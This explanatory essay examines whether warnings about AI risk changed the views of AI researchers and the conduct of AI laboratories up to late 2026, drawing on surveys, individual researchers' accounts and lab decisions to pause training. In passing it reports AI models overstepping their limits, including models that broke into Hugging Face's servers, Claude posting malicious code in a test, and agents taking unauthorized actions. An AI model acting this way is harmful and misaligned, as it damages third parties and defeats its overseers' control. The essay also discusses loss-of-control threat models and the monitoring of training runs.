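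But researchers were no more worried in 2023 than in 2022. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell back to its 2016 level, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. AI Impacts invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, but the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues answered much like the rest.

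The question's wording partly explains this. Participants had to assume that the machines would arrive, so those who now expected them sooner had no strong reason to change their answers. However, AI Impacts also asked some participants, without that assumption, how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. The median was 5% in both years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

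If these answers are roughly right, the public statements of 2023 may have revealed concern more than they created it. A researcher who had put the chance of disaster at 5% in 2016 could have signed the statement on extinction without changing their mind. The difference in 2023 was that Hinton and the heads of the laboratories were signing too. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

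"Concern" may be too strong a word for some of these answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines. She uses this to show that campaigners did not produce the result by replying in greater numbers. This is good evidence against that explanation, but it also suggests that many people came up with 5% on the spot because they were asked for a number.

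The 5% figure may depend heavily on how people express small chances. In one experiment, members of the public estimated AI's existential risk to be nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers have more practice with probabilities, but some may still write 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". If so, the figure could stay the same while their fears changed.

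Other answers in the series changed earlier. About half the researchers in 2016 thought society should give more priority to research on AI safety, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of this rise came before ChatGPT. Researchers also took more seriously Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced machine may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. The slow spread of the arguments could explain these changes, but language models also improved greatly over the same six years, so we cannot attribute all of the change to the arguments.

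In 2023, 55% of researchers thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The share was only slightly lower than in 2022.

A low response rate could still have distorted these results if worried people were more willing to reply. People who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk can differ from the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50% to almost the same question before the discussion began. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could find, paying participants and leaving risk out of the invitation. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up.

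Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the extinction question and still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers. Researchers have since watched machines prove major theorems and may not give the same answers now.

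### What Hinton and Bengio said had changed their minds

The most famous changes of mind look much more like reactions to new machines than to arguments. Geoffrey Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would be more intelligent than people. He was impressed that GPT-4 knew far more than any person and could already do simple reasoning.

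Hinton also argued that many copies of a digital model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly. He compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned. The point about copying holds for digital computers in general, so somebody could have made it decades earlier, but it mattered much more once a digital model could learn things that people found impressive.

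Like the survey participants, he had changed his estimate of how capable the machines would become and how soon. But he needed older reasoning to conclude that such machines could be dangerous. His "nightmare scenario", in which systems allowed to create their own subgoals decided that they needed more power, was very close to Bostrom's argument. GPT-4 had not tried to seize power, so observing it could not have been enough to give him this fear.

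Hinton also waited until he left Google to speak freely, so his resignation marked a change in what he was willing to say as well as in what he believed.

Yoshua Bengio knew the arguments years before he signed the pause letter. He had signed the open letter on AI safety in 2015, and he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade and would really like someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. But in April 2023 he explained his decision to sign the pause letter by citing an "unexpected acceleration" and added, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Matuschak (2023) reproduces the statement in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*.

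Bengio explained the delay in an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career he had not thought about harmful uses of his research, because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities" and the work was academic. He now thought this was short-sighted, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

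According to TIME, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and took all winter and much of the spring to begin adjusting to how quickly AI might surpass people. He found it psychologically hard to accept that work he had expected to benefit humanity might be catastrophic. ChatGPT seems to have prompted him to reconsider arguments he already knew, and he had months to do so. Douglas Hofstadter, who had been afraid for much longer, also cited the speed of progress when he spoke out that June.

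These accounts deserve some weight because Hinton and Bengio had little to gain from admitting that they had been wrong. But people are not always reliable about why they changed their minds, and Weizenbaum explained his own change differently at different times. Reporters can also add mistakes. Bengio (2023) corrected a BBC headline that quoted him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, saying he had never told anyone in the media that.

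The stories people hear are also a biased sample. A famous scientist who becomes frightened of his own invention makes news, but a less famous one who becomes calmer after using ChatGPT for a year usually does not. The fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023 suggests there may have been a fair number of these calmer researchers.

### Researchers who were not alarmed

Yann LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and rejected their warning. A University College London survey suggests that most researchers were closer to his attitude than to theirs. The resulting paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026, but the survey answers date from June and July 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-4.

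One survey was sent to 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects, and its results cover 4,260 replies. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. One respondent wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

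The 3% leaves out some closely related fears, because the researchers who coded the answers put worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment in separate categories. Adding these would bring the total to about 12%, still a small minority, or less if any answers fell into more than one category.

These answers are consistent with the 5% median from AI Impacts. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening and has hurt people they know. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns when it asked about several dangers, with 86% of researchers saying that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the London survey suggests that extinction was not the main worry for most researchers who gave it a noticeable probability.

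O'Donovan and colleagues criticised AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who could forecast catastrophe, which they thought hid how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions were. They had a point about the format, since an open question let people raise concerns that nobody had listed. But their own sample was weaker. They did not pay participants, and their 7.6% response rate counted everyone who started the survey, while the replies they analysed came from about 4% of the people they contacted.

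About half of the respondents thought that general AI was inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. Expecting very capable machines therefore seems to make alarm more likely, though still uncommon.

Gates's interviews suggest why. A researcher who dismissed the danger because general AI was centuries away had to reconsider after GPT-4, and Bengio's account fits this pattern well. A researcher who believed that engineers would find the faults in testing had no such reason to reconsider. ChatGPT might even have reassured that researcher, since OpenAI had trained it to refuse many harmful requests and it mostly behaved as intended. To refute this second view, new machines would have to misbehave in ways that engineers could not fix, not just be more capable.

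This would also explain how the expected date could move by 13 years while the median estimate of danger did not change. The explanation fits but is unconfirmed, because AI Impacts collected its participants' estimates, while the reasons Gates recorded came from a different group.

More recent interviews point to greater concern among leading researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people from universities and the major laboratories, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The laboratory researchers may have been reacting to stronger systems that outsiders had not seen, but people who already expected rapid progress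 may also have been more likely to join a laboratory. With only 25 participants, the interviews cannot represent the whole field.

### Asking the same people twice

Repeated surveys of different people can hide changes of opinion. Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers always answer 5%, while 20 rise from 1% to 20% and another 20 fall from 20% to 1%. The median and the mean stay the same, although 40 people have changed their minds. In a young, fast-growing field, the average can also change when newcomers arrive, even if nobody already in the field has changed their mind.

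*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies to survey the same researchers twice. It compares the answers that 49 people gave in 2016 and 2019. As a group, they gave even odds of machines that could do every task by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. The change was not statistically significant in so small a group, but it does not support the idea that three years of progress had made them expect such machines sooner. The forecasts of the larger sample of new participants in 2019 hardly differed from those of 2016.

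For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute followed a bigger group through a more eventful period. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 AI experts and people with strong forecasting records rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Among experts and forecasters together, 15% raised their estimate by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one, so these larger changes mostly cancelled out. The rest stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

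That question was about the size of AI's effects, not the danger. A similar panel on extinction could show whether the 5% stayed stable because people kept their opinions or because their changes cancelled out. Participants would also have to give their reasons each time, before they knew how the machines would turn out, so that nobody had to rely on memory.

Even a good panel survey could not easily have separated the effects of arguments and new machines in 2023, because the pause letter followed GPT-4 so closely. An experiment could separate them by asking researchers the same questions before and after randomly giving each one early access to an unreleased model, a careful written case for the danger, both or neither. Repeating the questions a week and a year later would show whether the model or the written case had more effect, and whether either worked much better when combined with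 the other.

It would be quicker to interview Gates's subjects again. Their transcripts record what they thought of the arguments, and often why, months before ChatGPT. If those who said general AI was too distant are now much more worried, and those who trusted engineers to fix the problems are not, that would be good evidence that new machines change minds by removing one objection to the old arguments, namely that general AI is far off.

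## Did the warnings change what laboratories did?

Researchers can become much more worried about AI without their laboratory changing what it trains or when. Showing that a company acted on a warning requires finding a later decision that competition, the law or an accident would not have produced anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so the best evidence is usually that a company gave something up when rivals under the same pressures did not.

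### Google's principles, 2018 to 2025

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

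The decision on Maven meets the standard. No law or accident forced it on Google, and competition gave the company a reason to keep the work, because other companies wanted it and took it over. Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion is a less clear case. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, which might have kept it out anyway.

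The executives may have stopped the work more because they feared losing engineers than because they thought it was wrong, and their motive probably affected how long the decision lasted. Google laid off thousands of people in 2023 and dismissed about 50 more in 2024 over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, so its staff had much less power than in 2018. In February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

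Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter about military AI in 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, their employers were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers thought officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". If only one company refused, the other would probably take the work, so the signers had to persuade both, whereas the staff in 2018 had needed to persuade only their own employer.

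### What happened in the six months after March 2023

No major laboratory adopted the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in its March 2023 letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that summer.

Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he gave no sign that the letter had changed the company's schedule. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

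Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because laboratories could not have done much with the time. The models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so studying those dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

The comparison is reasonable for research on deception, which needs a model capable of it, but less convincing for security. In August 2026 OpenAI was still separating risky work from the internet and extending its monitoring to all training runs in which its stronger models used tools. Engineers could have begun much of this in 2023, when the models were weaker and mistakes were less harmful. The letter's signatories had also asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts, which did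 not require a more dangerous model either.

### Written promises to stop

The companies did start writing safety frameworks. A framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a model with that ability. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Advocates hoped that companies would develop safeguards early to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own public standard.

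The companies' frameworks worked to some extent. Following them, Anthropic and OpenAI added extra safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, though no competitor or law had forced them to. Both companies still released their models, but limited what the models would do for users.

Anthropic's framework had gone further. PC Gamer quotes an early version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work falls behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, in what Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* describes as the third version of the policy. In PC Gamer's summary, the company reasoned that a pause was pointless while everybody else pushed ahead.

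Anthropic announced no training pause while the promise was in force, but announced one about six months after dropping it. The written commitment was a poor guide to what the company would do, because nothing triggered it while it was in force and something else prompted the later pause.

### The training pauses of August 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in response to a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's servers. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when it was still holding back its largest planned run. The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

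OpenAI attributed the pause to the incident and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). If so, the framework contributed to the delay, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking ability. But OpenAI set the threshold and can change it, and it was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the large run on 28 August under its new safety and security requirements.

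On 14 August Anthropic said that its safeguards, described in a 186-page report, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). About two weeks later it revealed that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. This pause too followed incidents, including the UK test in which Claude posted malicious code. Most of the work had resumed before Anthropic disclosed the pause (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

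Some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that laboratory employees had published on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who called the pauses a possible success for the statement but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". The commentator thus largely conceded that the pauses were a response to the incidents. A company whose models have just broken into another company's servers has strong reasons to stop and repair its systems, whether or not its staff have signed a statement.

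The incidents alone may not explain the pauses. Every major laboratory had reported a cyber incident, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed a training pause. They may have taken the warnings more seriously than Google and Meta. But OpenAI had also had the worst incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public, which Google and Meta had done long before. A comparison of four companies with this many differences cannot show which difference mattered.

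### Six weeks in November

The strongest recent candidate for a warning that changed what a laboratory did is the delay Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text.) Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards rules he wanted governments to adopt.

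No law required the delay, and competition was a reason to avoid it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. In September, however, he had said that faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him AI companies must slow down. So an incident probably did contribute to the delay, though less directly than in August. He had got the idea of slowing down from the warnings years earlier, but had thought it made little sense until the machines changed.

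The table compares what the letter asked for in 2023 with what two companies did in 2026.

| | Requested, March 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six months | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | At least six weeks |
| Who stops | Every laboratory | One company | One company |
| Work affected | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Pretraining of one model |
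| Use of the time | Writing shared safety rules | Securing and monitoring training | Improving security and alignment |

Six weeks is about a quarter of six months, but the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated the effect using its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median postponement of only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can presumably begin the run in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. Amodei had written that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but gaining even one year would take more than 100 such delays at two to three days each.

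The group wants a much longer slowdown, and its estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds itself up. The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the estimate would leave out that benefit to the public. Paul Christiano had proposed a longer halt that month to prevent such theft. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have had the same weakness as Anthropic's, because researchers could have kept improving their methods and then trained a better model when it ended.

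Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explained that the gain is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by four weeks. These estimates roughly agree, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so one does not confirm the other.

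The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less impressed. He had compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. After reading the second, he revised that speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wanted the industry to stop. Amodei thinks stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

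### Agreed limits and voluntary commitments

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed people's abilities, with safeguards required before each further step. The limits would be "evolving", which Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

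That is too harsh on the idea of safeguards at each step, which could delay a model considerably. A bigger problem is the measure OpenAI suggested, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equal to a choice among eight equally likely words, and lower is better. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. The proposal will count as acting on the warnings if a company one day stops short of a limit it could have passed.

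The commitments made to the White House are also statements of intent. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*). They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits and oversight by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the commitments more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine also reported that the government was considering making the terms binding.

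Five of the six had made voluntary promises to the previous administration. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made them in July 2023, and eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists testing before release, protection against insiders, labels on AI-generated content and sharing information about risks. These practices were useful, but companies could adopt all of them without changing their training schedules. Auditors could make the accord more effective than the earlier promises if they can report bad practice to someone with the power to stop it. Until they can, these warnings count as absorbed by the companies, under the definitions used for the earlier warnings.

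### Pay, contracts and silence

One explanation for how little has changed is that the people who know most could lose a lot of money by speaking out. Many laboratory employees hold shares in their company worth far more than their salary. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the story came out, Altman apologised, said he had not known about the provision, and released former employees from it.

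The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to drop such agreements, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

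Speaking had become easier by July 2026, but not for everyone. Of the first 1,134 people to sign "Pacing the Frontier", 267, or nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They did so even though Amodei had signed the statement and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some may have feared strangers on the internet more than their managers. But if people hesitate to put their names to a request their employer supports, far fewer would probably sign one it opposes.

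Employees still have some power, because laboratories compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave. Google's staff used that power in 2018. Several senior people responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Amodei says he uses the same pressure deliberately. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention safety anyway, which may mislead the other companies about what recruits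 care about.

### What company heads gain by signing

Another explanation is that warnings are good for business. A chief executive who says AI could end humanity is also saying that the company's product is very powerful. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to follow them, and a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff. Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart after the company refused the Pentagon's demands, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that being the responsible AI company "was always a market position, not a moral one", and notes that Anthropic warned about the technology just after raising money and filing to sell shares.

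Investors did not punish the delay in November either. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below its offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The company's caution may have reassured investors, or they may have agreed with the AI Futures Project that six weeks would make little difference. In either case, the delay seems to have cost Anthropic less than Amodei implied.

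According to Atlas Daily, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks the race might not have become so intense if the laboratories had lobbied for laws that made their own promises binding. Whether a laboratory lobbied for such laws is a fair test of its sincerity, because a binding rule would restrain its rivals too. OpenAI lobbied in 2024 against a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. Anthropic also opposed an early version, although it later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei now proposes federal rules that include mandatory testing, waiting periods and a government power to block dangerous models. His proposal is hard to explain as advertising, because Anthropic would have to follow the rules too.

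Self-interest is hard to test as an explanation because it fits almost anything a company does. A pause can be explained as a way to impress investors, and carrying on as a pursuit of revenue. The explanation makes a clear prediction only when caution costs money and nobody outside would notice its absence. In those cases, a company that signs a warning for show should skimp on precautions.

### Fear of rivals

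The companies say they mean what they sign but cannot slow down alone. The employees wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the company heads' statements fit a different example from game theory better.

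Suppose two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 8, a race between them at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 10, each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to slow down will hold only if someone punishes violations. But if an uncontrolled AI would harm the winner too, racing alone might be worth only 6. Each laboratory would then prefer to slow down if it was sure the other would. A company head who says "I would stop if the others did" is claiming to be in this second situation, where reliable inspection might be enough to sustain an agreement.

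Companies may also break competition law if they agree with competitors to restrict what they produce. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. This legal risk is a good reason to ask for a law, but a company can still decide on its own to wait.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without an agreement, and both still had leading models afterwards. This somewhat weakens the explanation that laboratories could not slow down alone, since these two were able to slow down more than they had suggested. The pauses lasted weeks rather than months. The companies may have been unable to pause for longer without falling behind, or they may have been unwilling to.

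Fear of rivals also helps explain why some people responded to the warnings by founding more laboratories to build the technology they had been warned about, which most of those who gave the warnings did not want. Musk, who had publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he did not trust Google with the technology. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they thought they could build AI more carefully. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has drawn others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible.

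### What internal records could settle

Public statements can't show which explanation is right, because a sincere company and a calculating one would publish much the same words. Anthropic's training schedule from early autumn would be more useful. If it shows that the chips, data and staff were ready in November, the company did hold back a run it could have started. If the run was already behind schedule for technical reasons, the company may have given a safety reason for a delay that would have happened anyway.

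OpenAI's messages from around 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have reached the critical level, would show whether the framework constrained anyone. The best evidence would be an argument in which someone senior wanted to release the model sooner, or to raise the threshold, and lost. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", so earlier drafts could show whether the company removed anything that would have obliged it to slow down.

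Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, independent inspectors who are supposed to see roughly what employees see. They could confirm that training had stopped, but would have more difficulty establishing why the company stopped it.

Leaks and lawsuits sometimes reveal why laboratories acted as they did. During the dispute over Maven, newspapers published an email in which Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the contract. The email shows that people at Google foresaw the public reaction, but advice about publicity reveals little about whether they thought the work was wrong.

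An email released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is more informative. In May 2015, before the company existed, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman had no product to advertise and was not writing for the public, so the email supports the view that company heads mean what they say and fear their rivals. But he was also proposing a new laboratory to Musk, who was very rich and already worried about Google.
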